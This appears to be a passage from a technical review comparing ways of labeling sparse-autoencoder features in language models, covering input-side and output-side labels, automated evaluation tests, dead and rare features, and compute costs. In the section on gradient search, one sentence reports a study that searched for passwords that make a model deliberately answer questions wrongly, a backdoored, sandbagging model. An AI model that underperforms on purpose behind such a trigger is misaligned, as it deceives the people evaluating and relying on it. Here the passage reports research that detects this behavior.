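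A score of 50% is therefore less impressive than it looks. If the judge recognizes the right set for a fraction $k$ of the features and guesses for the rest, the score is

$$S = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{3S-1}{2}$$

A score of 50% means that the judge recognized the right set for 25% of the features, and a score of 40% means only 10%.

Half the passages probably contribute little, because turning a feature down seldom makes the model write about anything related to the label. For example, when Gur-Arieh and colleagues slightly turned down the "urgent global issues" feature, the model wrote about two films from the 1990s, repeated that it didn't know, and gave instructions for software development. Such passages make the right set harder to recognize, whichever method produced the label.

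The published paper names GPT-4o mini as the judge, chosen to save money on long prompts. Its January 2025 preprint names Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the two versions share many scores, so it isn't clear which model produced them.

### Scores for single methods

These are the percentages of labels that passed the input test, averaged across layers:

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|
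| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 56.6 | 50.1 | 44.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50.4 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 30.3 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56.4 | 20.2 | 25.4 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 44.4 | 23.7 | 25.4 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 39.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 85.6 | 71.2 | 74.0 |

MaxAct did best in every row. With the seven groups weighted equally, it led the other two methods by more than 20 points on average.

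The output test produced a much closer contest:

| Features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | ±2.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | ±2.1–2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | ±2.6–2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | ±2.9 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | ±2.3 |
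| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | ±2.8–2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | ±1.9 |

The case for output-side labels is strongest for Gemma's residual features and for the neurons. VocabProj leads MaxAct by 7.3 points on the Gemma features and by 8.9 points on the neurons. If the judge guessed whenever it did not recognize the right set, it recognized the set for about 35% of the Gemma features with VocabProj labels and 24% with MaxAct labels.

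Elsewhere the advantage shrinks or disappears. VocabProj scored higher than MaxAct in only four of the seven groups, and it scored 7.6 points lower on Llama's residual features. On GPT-2's residual features, all three methods scored about the same. TokenChange was more consistent. It scored higher than MaxAct in six groups, though in three of those the lead was small enough to be chance. Averaged over the groups, VocabProj scored about 2 points higher than MaxAct, and TokenChange scored about 3 points higher. Gur-Arieh and colleagues write that the output-side methods beat MaxAct on the output test across all models and feature types, but their own figures for Llama and GPT-2 contradict this.

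The result for Llama's residual features is also odd because labels written from activating text passed the output test 72% of the time but the input test only 30%. The paper does not explain why. The high output score does not seem to depend on the particular judge model. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran the output test on two layers of the same family of SAEs with a newer evaluation model, and Neuronpedia's standard labels scored 69% in both layers.

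Features from MLP layers had low output scores under every method. MaxAct scored 35.1% on Gemma's MLP features, barely above guessing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually, which could make its features harder to steer. But they matched the steering strengths, so the MLP features should have changed the next-token prediction about as much as the residual features did. The change may be harder to recognize in the text.

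VocabProj's output scores were worst in early layers and improved in later ones, as one would expect of a method that ignores the layers between a feature and the output.

### Can VocabProj replace MaxAct?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the output-side methods can often replace MaxAct even on the input test, using a small fraction of the computation. They cite labels written from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists together, which passed the input test 53.1% of the time on Gemma's residual features, 3.5 points below MaxAct.

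This was the most favorable of the seven groups. The same combination was 9 points behind MaxAct on Llama's residual features, 26 behind on Gemma's MLP features and 34 behind on Llama's. On GPT-2's MLP features it passed only 7.1% of the time, so predictions of activations based on these labels would nearly always be wrong.

Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which may partly explain its good result. This can't be the full explanation, because GPT-2 does the same and VocabProj passed the input test for only 24% of GPT-2's residual features.

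### Better activation-based labels

For the neurons, poor labels don't seem to be the only reason MaxAct describes effects poorly. MaxAct++ raised the input score from 85.6% to 89.8%, but it raised the output score only from 36.9% to 39.0%, well below VocabProj's 45.8%.

He, Zhao and colleagues scored Neuronpedia's standard labels, written by GPT-4o mini, and labels that GPT-5 wrote for the same features. Over six layers in three models, switching to GPT-5 raised the input score by 13 points on average and the output score by only 3. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for instance, the input score rose from 62.7% to 77.0%, while the output score rose from 62.7% to 63.3%. A more capable explainer extracts more information from activating text, but the text apparently contains only limited information about the feature's effects.

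He and colleagues also trained an explainer, using the activations that its labels produced as the reward. Its output scores were on average nearly 5 points higher than those of the GPT-5 labels, although the reward didn't measure effects on the output. The explainer writes its label from the feature's direction, which also determines what the feature adds to the stream, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that activating texts are enough.

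### Combining the evidence

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the methods in two ways. One is a raw ensemble, in which the explainer receives the evidence from several methods at once and writes one label. The prompt contains the activating sentences, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, followed by the list of output tokens. Its instructions are to describe in one or two sentences what triggers the feature and what the feature does once triggered. The label in the prompt's worked example describes a neuron that finds present-tense verbs ending in "-ing" and then outputs words about direction or movement.

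A concatenated ensemble joins the finished labels. Using a language model to summarize the separate labels in one description did worse in every case.

The next table compares the ensembles of all three methods with the best single method in each group. The best single method often differs between the two tests.

| Features | Input: single | Input: raw | Input: concatenated | Output: single | Output: raw | Output: concatenated |
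|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 56.6 | 66.6 | 57.7 | 56.5 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50.4 | 55.7 | 31.6 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 30.3 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 72.0 | 71.2 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56.4 | 62.7 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 51.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 44.4 | 60.4 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 39.7 | 50.2 | 24.4 | 38.3 | 37.1 | 37.2 |
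| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 89.8 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 45.8 | 41.8 | 44.6 |

On the input test, the raw ensemble beat every individual method for all six groups of SAE features, and only MaxAct++ beat it on the neurons. Token lists alone are poor guides to what activates a feature, yet adding them to the activating sentences raised the score by 5 to 16 points. The related words may help the explainer identify which of the sentences' common traits activates the feature.

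On the output test, an ensemble scored about 10 points higher than the best single method for both groups of Gemma features. The gain was at most about 3 points in the other groups, with no gain for GPT-2's MLP features or the neurons.

Even for Gemma, more evidence did not always help. On the residual features, VocabProj alone scored 56.5% on the output test. Adding the activating sentences lowered this to 52.0%, while adding the TokenChange list instead raised it to 63.0%. When given both sentences and a noisy list of tokens, the explainer may give more weight to the sentences, which would shift its label back toward describing the inputs.

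The raw ensemble had the higher input score in every group, and the concatenated ensemble had the higher output score in all but one group, though often by very little. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the format of the labels explains this difference. They suggest that a longer, more informative label makes it more likely that at least one generated sentence will activate the feature, while a concise label is easier to match to text. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the procedure, because the raw prompt asks for a sentence or two and concatenation joins three labels.

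The design of the two tests suggests a different explanation. In the output test, the judge only has to find one part of the label that fits one of the three sets, and a concatenation of three labels gives it three chances. In the input test, Gemini has to turn the whole label into five sentences. If two of the three labels describe outputs, most of the sentences may be about the wrong thing or may blend the topics. This fits the scores on Gemma's MLP features, where the concatenated label passes the input test 31.6% of the time, compared with 50.4% for the MaxAct label alone, even though it contains the entire MaxAct label. If this explanation is right, the output test also hardly penalizes a label for including something false.

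### Checks by people

The two studies with graduate students mentioned earlier checked the judge and the labels. One compared the judge with three students on VocabProj labels for 100 features, half from Gemma 2 2B and half from Llama 3.1 8B. With the margin in its favor, the judge passed against all three students (p = 0.03).

In the rating study, which covered only Gemma features, the six students compared labels from MaxAct, VocabProj and the raw ensemble of all three methods. The ranking matched the automatic tests: MaxAct did better than VocabProj on inputs but worse on outputs, and the ensemble did best on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the input ratings may overstate how well MaxAct did, because the students compared its labels with the same data the explainer had used to write them.

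The agreement between the students' ratings and the automatic tests supports those tests only for Gemma, where output-side labels had already scored better. The students rated no features from GPT-2 or Llama, so it is unknown whether people would also see no advantage for output-side labels in those models.

### How the two labels of one feature relate

If the two kinds of label usually agreed, there would be little reason to produce both. To see how often they do, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the MaxAct and VocabProj labels for 100 features from Gemma's smaller SAEs, half of them from MLP layers and half from the residual stream. They sorted the pairs into four groups:

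| Relation | Share | Activation-based label | VocabProj label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror, drama and fantasy | Storytelling genres, especially drama, horror and suspense |
| Composition | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction | 23% | Bird species and wildlife activities | Birdwatching and ornithology |
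| Different | 13% | Notable places, organizations or events | Self-reflection, purpose and generalization |

In a composition, the labels describe different aspects of the feature that make sense together. The feature for "war" in business settings is the clearest case. The example in the table suggests a feature that promotes units of time when the text is about events, which tend to have dates. In an abstraction, the output tokens express a broader concept than the activating texts do. Abstraction is hard to distinguish from similarity, and someone else might well have put the bird feature in the similarity group.

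The mismatch in the last example may be partly due to a bad label. TokenChange's label for the same feature is about variations of the word "general". If those variations were also at the top of the projected list, the explainer probably described a simple set of words as a theme about identity and literature. Labels can therefore differ even when what activates a feature is consistent with what it does.

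These shares apply only to labels that passed both tests, which leaves out most features. If the two tests were independent, about 28% of the VocabProj labels for Gemma's residual features and about 8% for its MLP features would pass both. Requiring both also makes similar labels more likely, because a VocabProj label passes the input test only if it at least partly describes the inputs. For example, sentences about armies and battles might not activate the business "war" feature. Its VocabProj label would then fail the input test, and the pair would be left out of the comparison. The share of all features with similar labels is therefore probably lower than 41%.

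Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in a newer classification of features from Gemma 2 2B. They require the input label to pass only an input test and the output label to pass only an output test, and 215 of their 250 features qualified. The two labels meant the same thing for 29.3% of these features. The meanings differed but were connected for 63.7%, including a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". They found no connection for the remaining 7%, including a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

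The categories are too subjective for a close comparison between the studies. Two researchers who independently sorted 40 of Liu and colleagues' features agreed on 70% of them, and the tourism feature in the 2025 sort could have been counted as similar. Still, in both studies most pairs of labels differed in meaning and only a small minority seemed unrelated. A researcher with only one of the two labels will often miss something about the feature, but what is missing is usually related to that label.

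### Does the output test favor labels made from words?

The judge is told to look for the label's literal words or its themes, and that noisy passages may still contain keywords. VocabProj and TokenChange labels come from lists of words that the feature is expected to promote. Output-side labels might therefore outscore input-side ones by supplying keywords, whether or not they describe the feature well. TokenChange has a further advantage because both its evidence and the test passages come from amplifying the feature in unrelated contexts.

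Part of this is legitimate, because a label that predicts which words will appear has predicted the effect of steering. The test is less fair to labels that describe tone or format, because they give the judge no keywords to look for. It may also hide the weaknesses of token lists for features that mainly affect tone or format.

But a preference for keywords can't fully explain the results, because VocabProj should then have beaten MaxAct everywhere, and it clearly lost on Llama's residual features. A more direct check would be to delete the words on a feature's list from the passages before the judge reads them. The label should still help the judge if it describes a real theme, but not if it only supplies keywords.

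Random error is a smaller worry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and their margins of error account for the number of features sampled but not for the choice of judge. When Liu and colleagues had two models apply a related output score, the models' pass-or-fail decisions matched 87.1% of the time, so about one verdict in eight depended on the judge. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence for a label. Over a thousand or more features, random errors would mostly cancel and move every method's score toward chance level, so they are more likely to hide a difference between methods than to create one.

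The wording of prompts could bias the comparison more seriously. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the output-side methods and the ensembles are sensitive to how the explainer's prompt is worded, especially when the evidence is long. A gap of 2 or 3 points between methods could therefore reflect the prompts as much as the evidence.

A good output score is also weak evidence about what a feature does in the contexts where it is normally active. TokenChange labels did poorly in those contexts in Liu and colleagues' test.

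## Labeling rare and inactive features without an activation dataset

MaxAct can't label a feature unless the dataset contains text that activates it. Most output-side methods don't need such text, because they compute the label from the feature's direction or turn the feature on artificially. But the label is hard to check if nobody has seen the feature activate naturally.

### Why a dataset misses features

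Suppose a feature is active on a fraction $r$ of tokens, and a researcher runs the model on $N$ tokens. The expected number of activations is $rN$. If activations are independent, the chance of seeing none is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-r)^N \approx e^{-rN}$$

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's sample as 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would activate about three times in it, which is little to base a label on. If activations were independent, the sample would miss a feature active on one token in ten million 73% of the time. The real chance of a miss is higher because activations cluster. For example, a text about an obscure disease mentions it repeatedly, and most samples contain no such text.

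SAEs are trained on far more text. One of the public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B was trained on more than 4 billion tokens, according to *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025). Over that much text, a feature active on one token in ten million would activate about 400 times.

Rare features can be easy to interpret. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the muscle below the lungs). The feature was active on only 159 of 500,000 samples, but its label was among the best in the study, with a detection score (F1) of 0.97 out of 1. The study found no correlation between how often a feature was active and how well its label predicted its activations.

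### "Dead" depends on the text

Paulo and colleagues counted activations for SAEs with 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B, using 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a large web dataset. They repeated the count with longer passages and with text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAEs' training data. These are the average shares per layer:

| Text | Tokens per passage | Active about 200 times or fewer | Never active |
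|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| RedPajama | 1,024 | not given | 5% |
| The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |

In an average layer, about 19,700 features were dead on the short RedPajama passages, but only about 1,300 were dead on the Pile. So, on average, at least 18,000 features per layer were dead on RedPajama but active on the Pile. Passage length also matters. The SAEs were trained on 1,024-token passages, and some features may depend on words hundreds of tokens back, which a 256-token passage can't contain.

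Dictionary size also affects how many features are rarely active. In the smaller SAEs for the same model, with about 16,000 features, only around 10% of features were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAEs learned more features specific to their training data. For features that activated, the dataset had little effect on label quality, with median detection scores of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. A poorly matched dataset therefore mainly reduces the number of features that can be labeled.

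Some features may be dead on any text. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many of these to the start of training. If $\mu$ is the model's average activation vector and $w$ is a feature's encoder vector, the value that decides whether the feature activates is

$$w \cdot x + b = (w \cdot \mu + b) + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Only the last term depends on the input. When a few dimensions have extremely large values, $\mu$ is long and the constant term can dominate. If the constant is −50 and the last term never exceeds 5, no input activates the feature. With the same SAE design, almost no features were dead in GPT-2, but 72% were dead in AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Only some of the features that start out dead revive during training.

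This matters for output-side labels because a feature that never activates learns very little. For the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, the gradient with respect to the decoder direction is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d_i}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = -2\,a_i\,(x-\hat{x})$$

which is zero whenever $a_i$ is zero. Unless the training includes an extra loss term for dead features, the direction stays close to its random starting point. VocabProj will still return a list for it, and the explainer will probably find a theme. A clearly coherent list, on the other hand, suggests that the feature was active at some point in training and that the labeling dataset missed it.

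### Which methods need activating text

| Method | Text needed to write the label |
|---|---|
| VocabProj | None |
| Query Lens, Jacobian lens | Ordinary text |
| TokenChange | Random prompts |
| Summarizing steered text | Neutral openings |
| Self-explanation without training | A question about the inserted feature |
| Paulo and colleagues' intervention labels | Ten prompts that activate the feature |
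| DAFI, with its default settings | The token on which the feature is most active |

So not every output-side method suits rare features. Paulo and colleagues use a cutoff of 200 activations, which excludes any feature active on less than one token in 50,000. But their labels describe what a feature does in contexts where it naturally occurs, which the methods at the top of the table can't establish.

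Methods that steer the model also need a steering strength. Researchers often set it to a multiple of the feature's highest recorded activation, but a dead feature has no recorded activations. Adjusting the strength to reach a target KL divergence avoids this problem.

Amplification is the only intervention left for a dead feature, because removing a feature changes nothing on text where it is inactive. This also rules out Liu and Deng's removal test and the geometry test of consistent effects.

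### The revival experiment

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether output-side labels could help find inputs for dead features. They had found that up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 SAEs were dead. They sampled 1,850 features from Gemma 2 2B that had no activations on Neuronpedia, spread evenly over layers and over residual and MLP SAEs. For each feature, they:

1. Had Gemini write 150 sentences that should activate the feature, judging by its labels.
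2. Collected the tokens that VocabProj and TokenChange had listed, from both the top and the bottom of each ranking.
3. Built 1,450 sequences from these tokens, each beginning with the start token that Gemma expects before any text. Some added a single token, and others a random mixture of 2, 3, 5, 12, 25 or 32.
4. Ran all 1,600 prompts and counted the feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

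This revived 491 residual features, reported as 62%, and 85 MLP features, reported as 9.1%. Those percentages imply about 790 residual and 930 MLP features, which is fewer than the 1,850 sampled. If half the sample were residual features, the residual rate would be 53%. At either rate, a large share of the residual features could activate.

The worked example is feature 64628, whose steered text was about games. Its projected tokens all relate to games and players, which led to its "gaming" label. The prompt that activated it was the heading "Player Agency" followed by "Choices and consequences, branching narratives", which could easily come from a document about game design.

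The method worked as intended here, since a label written without any activating text led to a plausible passage that activated the feature. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't report how strongly the feature activated, on which token, or how many of the other sentences about games activated it. If no others did, "gaming" is too broad a description of the inputs. The feature might respond to terms from game design, or to choices in stories.

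### What activated the revived features

Unlike this example, most of the 576 revived features (423, or 73%) responded to the start token followed by one token from the lists. Only 70 (12%) responded to a written sentence. The remaining 15% presumably needed a longer mixture. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't explain how they counted features that responded to several kinds of prompt. If they tried the shortest prompts first and recorded only the first success, sentences may have worked for more than 12% of the features.

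A feature that activates on a single-token prompt could also activate on that token in ordinary text. Many SAE features detect one particular word, and a feature for a rare word should activate wherever the word appears. This would be easy to check by putting the token in the middle of several ordinary sentences. If the feature activates there too, the token is a real trigger. If it activates only when the token comes directly after the start token, the result is little evidence of how the model uses the feature on ordinary text.

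There are reasons to be cautious about the start token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the extremely large values that models produce at a few token positions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these values occur mainly at the start token. A single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in activations with that token included and 3% without it. They also found 62 features in a Llama SAE that were active almost exclusively there. The effect is smaller in Gemma 2 2B, where one direction accounted for 78% of the variance. Delisle and Tan didn't test two-token prompts.

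Paulo and colleagues discard activations on the start token when labeling Gemma's features, because the SAEs' training excluded that position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't say whether they did the same. If they didn't, a feature that responds to the start token would have counted as revived no matter which tokens were on its list, because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the start token's activations are the same whatever follows.

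### Would random tokens do as well?

The experiment has no control group of unrelated prompts, but ordinary text would almost certainly have activated fewer of the features. The token sequences for one feature contain roughly 9,000 tokens, and the 150 sentences might add another 3,000. A feature with no activations in 3.2 million tokens is probably active on less than one token in a million, so it would have about a 1% chance of activating in 12,000 tokens of ordinary text.

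But random strings of tokens are not ordinary text, and they might activate features that ordinary text doesn't. About 400 of the prompts for each feature consisted of the start token and one other token. Suppose a dead feature responds, in that position, to a fraction $q$ of the vocabulary. The chance that at least one of 400 randomly chosen tokens activates it is

$$1-(1-q)^{400}$$

For $q = 0.25\%$, this is 63%, about the revival rate reported for residual features. So if dead residual features typically responded to one token in 400, or about 640 of the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, random tokens would have revived about as many of them as the listed tokens did. If most of those 640 tokens were rare, Neuronpedia's sample could easily have contained no text that starts with one.

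Gemma's design also gives good reason to expect the listed tokens to do better. Its embedding and unembedding matrices are the same, so a token near the top of a feature's VocabProj list has an embedding that points partly along the feature's decoder direction. Putting the token in the prompt adds this embedding to the residual stream. If the feature's encoder vector resembles its decoder direction, the feature should move closer to activating.

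This could explain why so few MLP features revived, since the input to an MLP SAE doesn't include the embedding. If so, revivals should be most common in early layers, where the embedding still makes up much of the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues don't break the results down by layer.

If this account is right, the lists are useful for finding inputs, but that doesn't confirm the labels. A token can activate a feature because of its embedding even if the explainer's theme for the whole list is wrong. Confirming a label requires showing that prompts that fit it activate the feature more often than similar prompts that don't. A simple control would be to run each feature on the 1,600 prompts written for another dead feature in the same layer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that labels of revived features often passed their output test, but they give no rate, and that test doesn't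 depend on the revival.

### Searching for an input directly

Instead of guessing inputs from a label, a researcher can search for them with the model's gradients. Graham and colleagues compared methods for doing this on 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their main method, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), starts with a prompt and uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the feature's activation. It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens that gives the feature an activation of $f(t)$, it maximizes

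$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

The second term rewards text to which the model assigns high probability. With $\lambda = 0$, the search often produces gibberish. Higher values give more fluent prompts but weaker activations. Graham and colleagues also tried two variants in which another language model periodically rewrites the prompts to make them more natural.

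On the Gemma features, all three versions found reasonably fluent prompts that activated about 95% of features more strongly than the strongest examples from a text corpus. Their prompts averaged 3.1 to 3.8 times the highest activation in those examples. GPT-4o, given each feature's Neuronpedia label and the corpus examples, wrote prompts that exceeded the corpus maximum for only 17% of features. Its prompts still averaged 0.45 times that maximum, so sentences written with good information about a feature often do activate it.

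The search can also reveal that a label is wrong. One feature's Neuronpedia label misled GPT-4o into writing prompts for the wrong thing, while the gradient search found that the feature mostly responds to the number "1". Another feature's corpus examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search found that famous people of the past activate it more strongly.

These results don't yet extend to dead features, because Graham and colleagues left out any feature active on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. A dead feature also has no gradient for the search to follow, so the search would have to use the value before the SAE's threshold, as Query Lens does.

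Features that need several words at once would remain difficult. In another of Graham and colleagues' tests, EPO looked for passwords that make a model deliberately answer questions wrongly. It found a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never found a two- or three-token password. The search changes one token at a time, and nothing guided it until the whole password was in place.

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, also found that searches get stuck and that the starting prompt strongly affects whether they succeed. Their method grows several groups of prompts separately before refining them with gradients, and it outperformed EPO on Gemma 2 2B features. The tokens on a feature's output-side list would be an obvious starting point. One run takes about 80 seconds on one GPU, so running the method once for each of the 19,700 features in one layer that were dead on RedPajama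 would take about 18 days.

### Active features with no stored activations

A feature can lack a record without being rare. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) uses SAE features to choose training examples for language models. It ranks 65,536 features in layer 24 of Gemma 3 12B, favoring those with a high average activation and a steady level when active. The same four features ranked highest in both of the paper's datasets.

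Swift and Psounis looked these four features up on Neuronpedia and found no stored activations for three of them. One of the three also had no label. The other two were labeled "possessive 's" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", but had no examples to check the labels against. The fourth feature was labeled "numbers after quotes" and did have examples. Its strongest activations were on spaces before numbers and on the apostrophes in "Let's" and "It's", which only partly fit the label.

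These features were among the most active in the researchers' own data, so the database was incomplete. The SAEs belong to a newer collection, Gemma Scope 2, so this finding doesn't show that Neuronpedia's records for Gemma 2 have similar gaps. Still, anyone who plans to study a "dead" feature should first run the model on some text to check whether the feature activates.

### A procedure for one rare feature

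1. Run the model on text similar to the SAE's training data, in passages of the same length as in training, and ignore the start token. Record the number of tokens. If there are no activations in $N$ tokens, the feature's rate is probably below $3/N$.
2. Record the highest value the feature reaches before the threshold. If it stays far below the threshold and hardly varies, the feature may be one that no input can activate.
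3. Write a label from the VocabProj and TokenChange lists, and allow the explainer to answer that there is no theme. For a feature in an early layer, use Query Lens as well.
4. Steer with the feature at matched strength on new openings. Check whether a judge can use the label to tell the steered text from text steered with other features.
5. Look for activating inputs with sentences based on the label, then with single tokens from the lists placed inside ordinary sentences, and finally with a gradient search. Run the same number of prompts from another feature's label as a control.
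6. If something activates the feature, change one part of the text at a time to find out what it responds to. Then test new sentences, including near misses.

The label should make clear which side it describes. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on LessWrong, reviewed 50 automatically written explanations and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven of the 19 apparently belonged to features best described by their outputs, which the explanations had failed to point out. For a rare feature, the wording can follow the evidence:

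| Evidence | What the label can say |
|---|---|
| A coherent token list | The feature's direction points toward words about X |
| Steered text that a judge can match to the label | Amplifying the feature makes the model write about X |
| Activation only on odd strings of tokens | The feature can activate, but its natural inputs are unknown |
| Activation on several new, fluent texts about X, but not on near misses or controls | The feature responds to X |

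A careful label for feature 64628 would be: "Amplifying this feature makes the model write about games and players. One written prompt about player choice activated it. The other inputs that activate it, and how often it activates in ordinary text, are unknown."

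## Cost and reliability across the methods

Most output-side methods do not need to search for activating texts, so they take very little compute to label one feature. This advantage can disappear when labeling a whole dictionary, because a single pass over a corpus records the activations of every feature, while steering requires running the model again for each one.

### What the published estimates count

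Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate the computation needed to label every MLP neuron in Gemma 2 2B, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations, such as one multiplication). The last column below is recalculated from the model's dimensions and does not come from their paper.

| Method | Published estimate | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 3.9·10¹⁶ | 3.2 million tokens at 1.2·10¹⁰ each |
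| VocabProj | 2.8·10¹⁴ | 240,000 neurons at 1.2·10⁹ each |
| TokenChange | 9.9·10¹³ | About 8,200 tokens at 1.2·10¹⁰ each |

The compute per token follows a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter, and Gemma 2 2B has about 2 billion parameters outside its embeddings. Each neuron requires multiplying a vector of 2,304 numbers by a matrix with 256,000 rows. The first two estimates therefore match the procedures they describe.

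The TokenChange estimate doesn't include a run for each neuron. It equals the compute needed to run 32 prompts of 128 tokens twice, once without steering and once with it, which is enough to test one of the model's 240,000 neurons. The estimates for Gemma 2 9B follow the same pattern. That model has 2.5 times as many neurons, so including a run for each would have cut the ratio of MaxAct's compute to TokenChange's by more than half. The ratio fell only from 390 to about 370.

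The paper gives no reason why the neurons could share a run. Batching doesn't help, because it processes several prompts side by side without reducing the arithmetic. Clamping many neurons in the same run would mix their effects. With a separate run for each neuron, at the 1,024 tokens the method calls for, the total is

$$239{,}616 \times 1{,}024 \times 1.2\cdot 10^{10} \approx 3\cdot 10^{18}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

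or about 77 times the cost of MaxAct. A careful implementation could roughly halve this by storing the unsteered activations and restarting each run at the neuron's own layer, but TokenChange would still be the most expensive of the three by a wide margin.

The rule of thumb also inflates the estimates for MaxAct and TokenChange. It assumes six operations per parameter, which is what a training step takes because it includes a backward pass. Running the model takes about two. Correcting this doesn't affect the comparison between MaxAct and TokenChange, but it reduces VocabProj's advantage over MaxAct from a factor of about 140 to about 46.

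### When a corpus pass becomes cheaper

The number of features at which steering costs as much as a corpus pass is

$$n = \frac{\text{tokens in the corpus}}{\text{steered tokens per feature}}$$

Steering with TokenChange takes about as much compute as a pass over a corpus of 3.2 million tokens when there are 3,125 features to label. With the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues use, the break-even point is about 9,800 features. Steering therefore takes less compute for a few dozen features, and the corpus pass takes far less for a dictionary of 131,072. This changes when the corpus is very large. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that MaxAct on the whole Pile takes seven to eight orders of magnitude more compute than the alternatives. Even with a separate run for every neuron, TokenChange would take roughly a thousandth of the compute that MaxAct needs on the Pile.

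VocabProj's compute also grows with the number of features, but each projection takes less arithmetic than running the model on a single token. VocabProj would have to describe more than 10 million features to need as much compute as running the model over the corpus, which doesn't happen in practice.

Liu and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when looking for inputs. Their agent, DAFI, can search for activating tokens without a corpus by placing each of Gemma's 255,994 ordinary tokens after the start token. This scan takes 512,000 tokens and covers every feature, but some features then need more scans with other contexts. In a test on 100 features, five accounted for all 29 extra scans, which used 8.3 million tokens.

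Labeling a single feature with DAFI took an average of 0.59 million tokens across the 100 features, 87% less than the 4.7 million that Liu and colleagues count behind Neuronpedia's records for these SAEs. Labeling all 100 together took 8.8 million, 86% more than the corpus. If token use grows at the average rate, the corpus requires fewer tokens after about 51 features. DAFI ran its extra scans for one feature at a time. Liu and colleagues point out that recording every active feature in each scan would spread the tokens used across more features.

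### The methods side by side

The next table gives compute in tokens run through the model being studied, for one feature and for a dictionary of 16,384 features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The figures are calculated from each study's settings and exclude compute for the explainer and for any search for a steering strength.

| Method | Data needed | One feature | 16,384 features | Effects counted | Typical failure |
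|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | A corpus | 3.2 million | 3.2 million | None | Label doesn't predict the output |
| VocabProj | None | Less than 1 | A few thousand | Direct | Theme invented from a jumbled list |
| Query Lens | Ordinary text | 33,000 | 540 million | Direct and indirect, for small changes | Noise from effects that vary with context |
| Jacobian lens | Ordinary text | 295 million | 295 million | Direct and indirect, for small changes, including on later words | Poor readings in early layers |
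| TokenChange | Random prompts | 2,000 | 17 million | Total, at one strength | Opposite effects cancel |
| Paulo and colleagues' intervention labels | A corpus with enough activating prompts | 10 million | Up to 31 million | Total, where the feature is active | No label for rare features |
| DAFI | Activating texts, or a scan of the vocabulary | 0.6 million | 4.7 million, plus steered prompts | Total, where the feature is most active | Label may not hold at weak activations |
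| Summarizing steered text | Neutral openings | 600 | 5 million | Total, over a whole passage | Damaged text mistaken for a theme |
| Self-explanation, untrained | A question | 32 short answers | 520,000 short answers | Effect on an answer about the feature | Fluent guess |

The entries for Query Lens and the Jacobian lens are counts of passes that compute derivatives, which take more compute than ordinary passes. Fitting the Jacobian lens takes a lot of compute for one feature, but a researcher does it only once per model. With ten passages instead of 1,000, fitting it would take about 3 million tokens, close to the size of MaxAct's corpus.

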